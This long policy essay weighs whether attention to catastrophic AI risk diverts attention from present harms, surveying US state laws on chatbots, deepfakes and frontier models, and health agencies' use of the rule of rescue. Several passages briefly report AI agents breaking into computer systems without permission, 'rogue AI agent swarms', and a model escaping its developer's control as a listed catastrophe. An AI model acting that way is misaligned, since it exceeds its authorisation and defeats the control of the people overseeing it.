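Few people would dispute that talk of catastrophe attracts attention. Whether that attention would have done more good elsewhere depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it. Gebru and Bender think the scenarios are fantasies, so for them any attention to them is wasted. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept that present harms lose some attention and still think the trade-off worthwhile. The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms can't settle this disagreement, because one of its premises is that the risk is small or that nobody can reduce it.

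The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that attention to catastrophic AI risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

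This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and participants could report high concern about every risk. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, support for preventing extinction looked much weaker when people had to rank it against other issues. An experiment that made people divide a fixed budget between AI risks would be a stricter test of the distraction argument.

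In a 2023 essay, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald looked for real-world evidence that attention to existential risk from AI had reduced attention or resources for present harms. He found some reason to think it had not, though he considered none of the evidence conclusive. He examined new policies, internet searches, the online followings of AI ethics researchers, the funding of groups that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism, where campaigners have also had to choose between immediate and distant dangers.

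The main difficulty is that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Present harms could have gained attention because of that, but less than they would have without the warnings about extinction. Grunewald also wrote before Coefficient's yearly commitments grew from $168 million to over $1 billion.

### Grants, expert time and agendas

Even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. Whether funding for catastrophic AI risk takes money from work on present harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped worrying about AI, their money would be more likely to go to bed nets than to research on biased software. Berger said Coefficient doesn't spend more on American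 democracy, one of Humanity AI's priorities, because that cause is less neglected.

The timing doesn't suggest that foundations took money away from work on present harms either. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI made their pledge in the same year that Coefficient doubled its commitments to AI safety. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all existed before the public argument of 2023, so their interest can't have begun with the warnings that Gebru and Bender objected to.

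Expert time is probably scarcer than money. A researcher who spends a year studying whether models deceive their developers can't spend that year auditing hiring software. Funders focused on catastrophic risk can afford to recruit. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging about $60,000, to help people switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Some of these people might otherwise have worked on present harms, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

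The argument looks strongest for political agendas, because ministers and officials can deal with only a few subjects at once. The first international AI safety summit, which Britain held in November 2023, concentrated on risks from the most advanced models. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

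In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a large AI budget therefore set aside bias, which is one of the main present harms and the one whose victims are hardest to identify. But the government said the change was needed to concentrate on national security and crime, not on the danger of extinction, and it gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, whose work included AI-generated images of child abuse.

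## Which AI harms have become law

American states have passed many more laws about chatbots and deepfakes than about AI catastrophe. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, while only Illinois's legislature passed a new safety law for frontier models. By contrast, most philanthropic money for addressing AI's dangers goes to catastrophic risk. It is hard to tell whether named victims are the reason legislatures favoured chatbot and deepfake laws, because states also passed many laws about data centres, where the main threat to people is higher electricity bills.

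### Counting the laws

States passed 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The totals depend on what qualifies as an AI law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 for 2025, out of 1,208 bills. In MultiState's slightly earlier tally, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), 65 of the laws counted for that year, or 48%, restricted deepfakes.

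Companion chatbots became the most active area of AI legislation in 2026. By July, state legislators had introduced more than 100 bills about them and passed 14. Most of these laws require operators to warn users that a chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Democrats controlled six of the states that passed them and Republicans eight. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts only ten new laws, plus those that California and New York passed in 2025. Brennen's count of 14 includes "similar laws", which probably explains the difference.

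Frontier safety laws are much rarer. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York followed that December with the RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315 was the only new one in 2026. It hadn't become law when Brennen wrote in early July, but the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted by 3 August.

Connecticut's SB 5 is better classed as a chatbot law than as a fourth frontier safety law. It sets rules for companion chatbots and lets companies test AI products under relaxed requirements, but it doesn't make frontier developers assess risks, report incidents or hire auditors. Brennen describes only protection for those developers' employees if they report dangers. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, says the law "regulates frontier model developers", a phrase loose enough to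 fit Brennen's account.

More chatbot bills than catastrophic-risk bills became law mostly because legislators introduced more of them. About 14% of the chatbot bills had passed by July, close to MultiState's figure of 12% for all AI bills in 2025. Counted by state, the success rate was higher for chatbots than for catastrophic risk. Engine found chatbot bills in 34 states, and roughly 40% of those states passed one. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states with new bills on catastrophic risk, and one of them passed a law. With so few states, one more success would have doubled the rate.

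These figures suggest that chatbot deaths did more to put a subject on the agenda than to help any particular bill through.

The gap widened after July. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. New York followed in October with a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The features include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills for the year, in 37 states (*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

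### What frontier laws mean by catastrophe

The legislature passed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters and keep the ability to shut a model down. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom vetoed it partly because it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

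SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law is similar and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours (Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's almost exactly. Illinois also requires yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2028.

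Under SB 53, a frontier model is one that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to either

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage,

in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

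SB 53's two thresholds are roughly consistent. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing 50 deaths is worth $710 million. Both thresholds are far below extinction, which would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of humanity. A legislator could therefore support SB 53 to prevent a disaster on the scale of an air crash, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

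SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also requires that the deaths in a catastrophe come from a "single incident." It would cover an attack in which a model helped someone kill 60 strangers, but not 60 deaths in 60 different homes that a chatbot contributed to, though each of those might have a named victim and a grieving family. California deals with such separate deaths through its chatbot laws.

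### Families and deepfake targets

Bereaved parents took part in several of the chatbot debates. Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, died in 2024, and that October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots. She later campaigned for SB 243, a California chatbot bill introduced in January 2025. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee the following month. In October the subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning companion chatbots for minors nationwide. Newsom signed SB 243 the same month.

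Yet Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that October, while two families' stories about their children were fresh in the news. To protect children like theirs, it would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them in certain ways. Only two weeks before the veto, he had signed SB 53, the frontier law, even though nobody could name the people it would protect.

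The bill's supporters then turned it into a ballot initiative, and the Raines kept campaigning for rules in California (CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026)). On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) mentions the "horror stories" behind some of them. A picture published with Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria, holding up his photograph that day between two state assembly members.

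In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died within a year of first using AI chatbots. Colorado passed a companion-chatbot law in 2026 that takes effect in 2027. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), which features Montoya, reports that technology companies were trying to word such laws to exempt some key products. A child's death may have more influence on whether a law passes than on which companies it covers.

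Victims of deepfakes have had the clearest success in Congress. Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude images of her, campaigned for the Take It Down Act with her senator, Ted Cruz. The House passed it 409 to 2, and it became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, whether real or AI-generated, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

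This doesn't prove that these laws would have failed without the victims. Legislators who already want a bill look for someone to testify for it, and reporters seldom write about a grieving parent whose bill died in committee. Steptoe's tracker of selected bills in five states includes several such failures. Illinois rejected a Companion AI Protection Act in the same session that it passed its frontier law, and a New York bill to let people sue over harmful deepfakes also failed.

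### A present harm with hidden victims

Legislators might respond more to chatbot deaths than to AI catastrophe because the deaths are already happening, or because the victims have names. Algorithmic bias is also already causing harm, but hardly any victim can show that it harmed her, so laws against it help to separate the two explanations. If legislators mainly favoured present harms over future ones, these laws should have done well.

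Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have done badly. In 2024 Colorado passed the first in America, covering decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent bias, run risk management programmes and assess their systems' effects. The legislature delayed the law, and in May 2026, before any of it had taken effect, replaced it with a weaker one based on notice and disclosure. Brennen calls 2026 a "near total collapse" for broad protection of this kind. In New York, bills to make banks and landlords test their software for bias failed. The state's Senate passed a Colorado-style act in June, but it still needed to pass the Assembly.

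This result favours identifiability over timing, but data centres complicate it.

| Harm | Already happening? | Can the public name victims? | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Yes | Yes | 65 laws in 2025 |
| Chatbots' effects on children | Yes | Yes | 14 laws by July 2026 |
| Biased decisions by algorithms | Yes | Rarely | Colorado replaced its broad law with a weaker one |
| Data centres' costs | Yes | Rarely | 28 laws by July 2026, many of them adding controls |
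| AI catastrophe | No | No | Two laws in 2025 and one in 2026 |

For 15 years, states had done little about data centres except offer them tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma told electricity companies to make large customers cover the costs they impose on the grid, Alabama set up reviews of large power contracts, and Idaho restricted the water that data centres can use for cooling. Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. These laws protect millions of customers from paying a little more each month, though no particular household's electricity bill became widely known.

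These customers know they are paying more. A woman whom biased software unfairly rejects usually has no reason to suspect it, so she doesn't complain to her representative. For a harm to become law, it may matter more that victims know they were harmed than that the public knows their names. Health insurance fits this idea, since patients know when an insurer has refused to pay, and at least six new laws in 2026 restricted insurers' use of AI. Pricing fits less well, because Connecticut and Nebraska passed laws on prices set by AI even though a shopper may not realise that somebody else paid less.

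The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm. It sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. The duties for model developers began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Lawmakers didn't need named victims to write either set of rules, though the rules against biased scoring have again been harder to put into effect.

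### Other reasons for the pattern

The best alternative explanation for the events of 2026 is a presidential order. In December 2025 Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and told other officials to explore withholding broadband money from states that passed them. The order listed child safety and data centre infrastructure among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states, and criticised Colorado's discrimination law. Legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with Washington would have passed roughly the same laws.

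Brennen thinks the order may have influenced which subjects states chose, but finds no simple sign that it deterred particular states from passing AI laws. Whether states with more broadband money at stake look more cautious depends on California. As of July, states that had passed AI laws stood to receive an average of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others. If California is counted among the states that passed laws, as Brennen expected it soon would be, the averages become $874 million and $780 million. The order also can't explain why nearly half of new AI laws in 2025 already concerned deepfakes. Trump may have exempted child safety partly because it was already popular, in which case earlier victims influenced the states through the order.

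Industry lobbying explains what happened to Colorado's law better than it explains the small number of frontier laws. The Colorado law would have applied to many employers, banks and hospitals as well as AI developers. It also faced a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined. Frontier laws affect only a few companies, and one of the largest, OpenAI, supported Illinois's bill. OpenAI had opposed similar proposals, but it described this one as a way for a few large states to set a national standard.

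Many states passed chatbot laws even though they impose costs on some of the same rich companies. Oregon's law even lets individuals sue. But companies have tried to narrow such laws, and trade associations still object to broad liability and inconsistent rules. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Craig Jones (2026) sets out these objections for one association, which wants "a consistent national approach".

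Cost seems to influence how strong a law is, whoever the victims are. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53. He also signed a chatbot law that required warnings and safety procedures, but vetoed one that could have kept many chatbots away from children. Colorado kept the duty to notify people and dropped the costlier duty to prevent bias. Only one of these three cases involved named victims, but the governments chose the cheaper rule in all of them.

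The effect of better evidence is harder to separate from that of identifiability, because a victim often supplies the evidence. A family can show legislators what a chatbot wrote to their child. Proof of bias requires statistics that companies may not release, and there is no record of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A legislator who cared only about proof would therefore favour many of the same bills as one who cared about the child. The data centre laws suggest that proof can be enough without a sympathetic victim, though a rising electricity bill isn't strong proof of what caused the increase.

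The count may also exaggerate how far legislation on catastrophic risk lags behind. A chatbot law in Idaho gives enforceable protection to people in Idaho, so every state has a reason to pass its own. A frontier law in California can protect everyone, because a model made safer to comply with it is safer in other states too. Other states therefore have less reason to act once the states where developers are most active have done so. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Three frontier laws might do as much as 30 would, but how well they protect people still depends on how strong they are.

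### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote online that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Several current Anthropic employees, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

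Their proposals varied widely, and several were older than the warnings:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems.
- Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control.
- Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would make large developers publish safety plans, but would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.
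- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and introduced it later that month.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

The bill from Trahan and Obernolte shows why counting proposals can mislead. It would create the first national rules on catastrophic AI risk, but one clause could suspend existing state laws on frontier AI, so some safety advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that Democrats were already divided over whether to compromise on such legislation.

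Congress passed none of these bills before the November elections. The House was due to meet for only four more days, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the danger a "hoax". The Senate Republican whip, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). OpenAI supported one set of Senate talks, but Anthropic was sceptical, and critics thought the talks might let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

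Johnson did schedule one AI-related bill for the week after the warnings. It concerned data centres.

States did more, but mostly on matters already under way. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws creating a system to approve and register AI auditors. California's legislature had finished its session by the end of August, so it must have passed both laws, and the children's laws of 10 September, before Coxon wrote anything. A few days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over "rogue AI incidents". In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

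### Messengers in place of victims

Coxon and his colleagues were identifiable people warning about a risk that had no victims to interview. Reporters could describe what Coxon had given up, and politicians could respond to a particular person instead of a probability. If lack of attention were the main obstacle to laws on catastrophic risk, people like them might help get those laws passed, as the Raines and Garcia did with laws on chatbots.

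They attracted attention, but they may not deserve all the credit. AI agents had recently broken into websites and other computer systems without permission. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill and wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger. Legislators could point to these incidents as events that had already happened, whereas extinction was only a prediction.

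Messengers also have to persuade people that they are right and honest, whereas few legislators would publicly doubt a parent's grief. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that AI companies' finances, rather than safety, could be the reason for talk of a slowdown. This suspicion is less convincing for Coxon, who gave up shares, than for executives who kept theirs.

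Deciding what to ask for is a harder problem. A parent can describe something a chatbot did and ask legislators to forbid it. The insiders described a danger from systems that don't exist yet, and members of Congress responded with proposals ranging from a committee to a ban. Solender described the members as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Thomas Birkland's work on earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that attention leads to policy more easily when experts already agree on what to do.

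Federal inaction doesn't show that messengers can't bring about laws. It is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk in particular, because Congress has been slow to act on other harms too. A year after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, it had not passed a chatbot law. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told senators in 2021 that the company knew its products could harm children. She was a single well-known messenger, and children had already been harmed, but Congress ended 2024 without passing the main online safety bill that followed her testimony.

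State legislatures are a better comparison, and most had finished for the year before the insiders spoke. Garcia sued in October 2024, two states passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and a larger number followed in 2026. If frontier laws followed the same timetable after September 2026, most would not pass until 2028. An earlier sign would be a large increase in frontier bills when legislatures meet again in January 2027, especially in states that had not considered any before.

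Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. Two weeks later their senators were debating how to set limits on AI quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). By December the party was arguing that the rapid development of AI demanded action, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) mentions fears that AI might escape human control. In the same week the Democratic representative Greg Landsman, who had called regulating AI "so straightforward" in September, announced plans for a single large bill combining proposals on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Any law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

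## How health agencies treat the rule of rescue

A public health service with a fixed budget can pay for an expensive drug only by doing less for other patients, whereas a legislature that passes a chatbot law rarely has to say what else it could have done with the money. Health agencies in Oregon, England and Australia have therefore spent decades deciding what to do about the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save an identified person even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. All three have made exceptions to their usual tests of value for money, but these mostly depend on how ill the patients are or how few there are, and hardly ever on whether they are identified.

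### What a threshold does

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year at 50% of full health is half a QALY. NICE divides a drug's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides, so a drug that costs £15,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs £30,000 per QALY. Until 2026, that was the most NICE would usually accept.

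Whether a threshold improves health overall depends on what the NHS could achieve by spending the money on something else. Health economists at York estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. The University of York's *Research says approval of new drugs by NICE is ‘doing more harm’* (2015) gives the example of a drug that adds £10 million a year to NHS costs:

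1. At £30,000 per QALY, the patients who take the drug gain 333 QALYs.
2. The NHS budget stays the same, so hospitals have £10 million less for other care.
3. At about £13,000 per QALY, other patients lose 773 QALYs.
4. Patients as a whole are 440 QALYs worse off.

The economists could also estimate which kinds of patients would be worse off, though nobody could identify the individuals. More people would die of cancer and of circulatory, respiratory and digestive diseases, and people with neurological or mental illnesses would have a worse quality of life.

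Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, made a similar calculation for drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that the drugs gave 19.8 million patients a total of 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion, or about £20,000 per QALY. The British health department assumes that existing services produce a QALY for £15,000. At that rate, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs, 1.25 million more than the drugs did, even though the drugs were on average well within NICE's limit.

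This result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. If other services needed £20,000 to produce a QALY, the drugs would have produced about as many QALYs as were lost elsewhere. Euronews (2024) also reported that the researchers didn't link the lost QALYs to any specific care. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, wrote in its reply, *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, that companies pay back what the NHS spends on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. These repayments reduce the drugs' actual cost.

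Hospital doctors sometimes know which patients will lose treatment to pay for a new drug. In 2006 NICE recommended Herceptin for early breast cancer without providing any extra money. Doctors in Norwich calculated that treating about 75 patients with the drug would cost their hospital £1.9 million a year, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *High Herceptin costs leave patients untreated, say UK doctors*. To pay for it, the hospital could stop giving post-surgery treatment to 355 other patients, 16 of whom it would have cured, or stop giving palliative chemotherapy to about 200. "These untreated patients will be people we know," the doctors wrote, as quoted in Disability Lib Dems' *Herceptin costs 'threaten care'*.

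Two NICE officials, Dillon and Littlejohns (2006), replied in *How much will Herceptin really cost?* that the drug was cost-effective and the NHS was right to provide it. The doctors' point holds even if the officials were correct. Some of the patients who lose out are identified people to the doctor who has to turn them away, even though they are statistical to a national committee.

### Oregon's list

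In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so it could spend more on basic care. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant, and the state refused to pay. He died that December while his family was still raising the money.

Oregon responded by trying to make its refusals to pay for treatment more systematic. It planned to cover everyone below the federal poverty line, rather than only people below 58% of it, and to afford this by covering fewer treatments. Officials held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey, according to *Priority setting in health care*. They then ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness.

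The first ranking favoured some minor treatments, such as capping teeth, over life-saving ones, such as removing an inflamed appendix. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If an appendectomy costs $4,000 and gives a patient 40 QALYs, it costs $100 per QALY. If a tooth cap costs $40 and gives a patient half a QALY over many years, it costs $80 per QALY and ranks higher. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap 100 teeth and gain 50 QALYs.

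After a public outcry, Oregon abandoned this method and moved life-saving treatments up the list. David Hadorn analysed the episode in 1991 and concluded that the ranking had conflicted with the rule of rescue. He thought that people "cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened", as März, Holm and Schlander recount in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (2021).

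But the list didn't name anyone, so the person with appendicitis was just as anonymous as the person with the bad tooth. Like contractualists, the public seems to have objected to letting many small benefits outweigh a life. Coby Howard's death helped to start the debate, but a preference for identified victims doesn't explain why people rejected the ranking.

Oregon has used a revised list since 1994. In 2026 it had 641 lines, each matching certain conditions with treatments, and the state generally paid for the 470 above a cutoff set by the legislature. The cutoff hasn't moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. No other state has copied the system, and *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* reports that it led to neither widespread rationing nor savings.

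The federal government has told Oregon to stop using the funding line by 1 January 2027. In January 2026 it confirmed that the state could no longer refuse care because of a treatment's rank, according to a letter from the Oregon Health Authority to legislators. Once the line is gone, Oregon will cover medically necessary treatment for more conditions, including fibromyalgia and tension headaches. The authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026) estimates that this will raise its payments to the organisations that run the programme by only 0.7%, so the line apparently excluded little expensive care. The list itself will remain as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary.

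### England's exceptions

NICE put the rule to its Citizens Council, a panel chosen to be broadly representative of British adults. Most members wanted to allow exceptions for people in desperate circumstances (*Rule of rescue*, 2006). NICE declined to adopt the rule, explaining that it also had to consider anonymous patients who might have nobody to argue for them.

NICE still says that it "cannot apply" the rule, which it defines as a desire to help an identifiable person whatever the cost. Victoria Charlton argues in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* that this definition makes the rule too easy to reject. The law requires NICE to consider costs, so it could never adopt a rule that ignored them.

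NICE has made exceptions on other grounds. In 2008 the NICE Citizens Council voted 24 to 2 for taking the severity of a disease into account. The next year, NICE began accepting up to £50,000 per QALY for some drugs that extended life by at least three months for people with less than two years to live. In 2022 it replaced this policy with a weight for severity, based on how much health people with a disease lose compared with others of the same age and sex. For example, if a disease leaves 30-year-olds with 20 QALYs instead of the usual 40, NICE counts each QALY they gain from treatment as 1.7. Somewhat less severe diseases get a weight of 1.2, and most get no extra weight.

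A severity weight applies to everyone with the disease, including people who haven't yet fallen ill, so it isn't a preference for identified patients. NICE's programme for very rare diseases is closer to one. Drugs in this programme can cost £100,000 per QALY, or up to £300,000 if the benefits are especially large. Charlton reported in 2021 that NICE had assessed 13 drugs this way and recommended all of them. None was for more than about 250 patients in Britain, and one manufacturer expected its drug to treat a single patient a year.

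Patients and carers can describe their experiences to NICE's committees, so committee members may meet a large share of the people their decision will affect when the disease is very rare. In one case, NICE twice provisionally rejected a drug for a brain disease that kills children by early adolescence. The disease affected 30 to 50 people in the country. NICE then approved the drug, apparently at around £300,000 per QALY. Charlton estimates that for each QALY gained at the programme's prices, other patients lose between 6 and 60, and suggests that NICE may have "succumbed to the identifiable victim effect".

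This is only a suggestion. Another plausible explanation is that a higher threshold may encourage research, since a company could struggle to recover the cost of developing a drug for 50 people at ordinary prices. NICE mentions this problem, but Charlton complains that NICE has never explained how much weight the problem deserves, or why drugs for slightly less rare diseases get no extra allowance.

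A young adult with a very rare disease may qualify for several exceptions at once, while a slightly older adult with a similarly serious but more common disease qualifies for none. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* points out that the threshold for the older patient's treatment could then be ten to fifteen times lower. That difference would be hard to justify to the older patient.

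NICE's ordinary threshold stayed the same from NICE's foundation in 1999 until 2026. On 1 December 2025 NICE announced a rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE (2026) confirmed in April that the change had taken effect. Ministers made the decision, although the government had agreed with the industry to keep the old threshold until 2029 (LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS new medicine spending*).

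The estimates of what other NHS services achieve would have supported a lower threshold. At the new upper limit of £35,000 per QALY, a drug that adds £10 million to NHS costs gives its patients 286 QALYs. If existing services produce a QALY for £15,000, other patients lose 667. For the most severe diseases, the weight of 1.7 raises the effective limit to £59,500. The practical effect may be modest, though, because NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates and expects the change to add three to five medicines a year.

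### Australia's written rule

In Australia, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) advises the government on which medicines to subsidise. It accepts the rule of rescue by name, but only if four conditions are all met. According to PBAC's *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* (2016), these are that

- no other treatment is available in Australia,
- the disease is severe, progressive and likely to cause early death,
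- very few patients have it, and
- the medicine helps enough to count as a rescue.

The committee considers the rule only when it would otherwise reject a medicine, and even then it takes cost-effectiveness into account. It has kept the conditions narrow because it thinks that the more medicines qualify, the less the rule will help each of them. One awkward result is that a second medicine for the same disease can't qualify, even if its manufacturer asks only for the same terms, because patients already have the first.

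None of these conditions requires anyone to know who the patients are. PBAC says its scheme "cannot cater for individual circumstances", but hospitals sometimes have to. WATAG's *Rule of Rescue* (2019) adapts the four conditions for public hospitals in Western Australia, which use them to decide whether an individual patient should get a medicine that isn't on the state's approved list.

| | Usual test | Exceptions | Rule of rescue |
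|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Position above or below a funding line, until 1 January 2027 | Life-saving treatments moved up the list | Influenced the revised ranking |
| NICE | £25,000–£35,000 per QALY | Extra weight for severe diseases; £100,000–£300,000 per QALY for very rare ones | Rejected |
| PBAC | Cost-effectiveness, with no fixed threshold | Medicines that meet all four conditions | Accepted within limits |

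### The Cancer Drugs Fund

Politicians can also bypass an agency. Between 2007 and 2014, NICE recommended 46% of the cancer drug uses it assessed, compared with 81% for other drugs. Cancer charities campaigned for better access, and the media regularly covered individual patients' cases. In October 2010 the government created the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that the NHS in England didn't routinely provide, and no other disease had a similar fund.

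The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) found that the fund had cost £968 million by March 2015. Spending in the year to March 2015 was £416 million, 48% over budget, which left less money for other services. More than 74,000 patients had received approval for a drug. In the two years from April 2013, 51% of the patients the fund supported got drugs that NICE had assessed but not recommended.

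It is hard to know how much patients benefited, because hospitals kept poor records. In 2014–15, only 7% of the records they submitted included a summary of what happened to the patient. *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) looked at evidence from clinical trials instead. Of the 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered in January 2015, only 18 had been shown to help patients live longer, by a median of 3.1 months. A drug can also be worth taking for other reasons, such as relieving symptoms, but on broader scales of benefit designed by cancer specialists, only 23 of the 47 uses met the American standard and nine met the European one.

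Other NHS patients probably lost much more than cancer patients gained. The University of York estimated that other patients would lose 21,645 QALYs if the fund spent its 2014–15 budget of £280 million. It actually spent £416 million, which at the same rate would mean a loss of about 32,000. Both figures are losses before subtracting what the fund's own patients gained. *NICE is too generous in approving drugs, analysis says* (Hawkes, 2015) reports that the York economists thought the money would have done five times as much good elsewhere. If so, the fund's patients gained only about 4,300 QALYs for the 21,645 that others lost.

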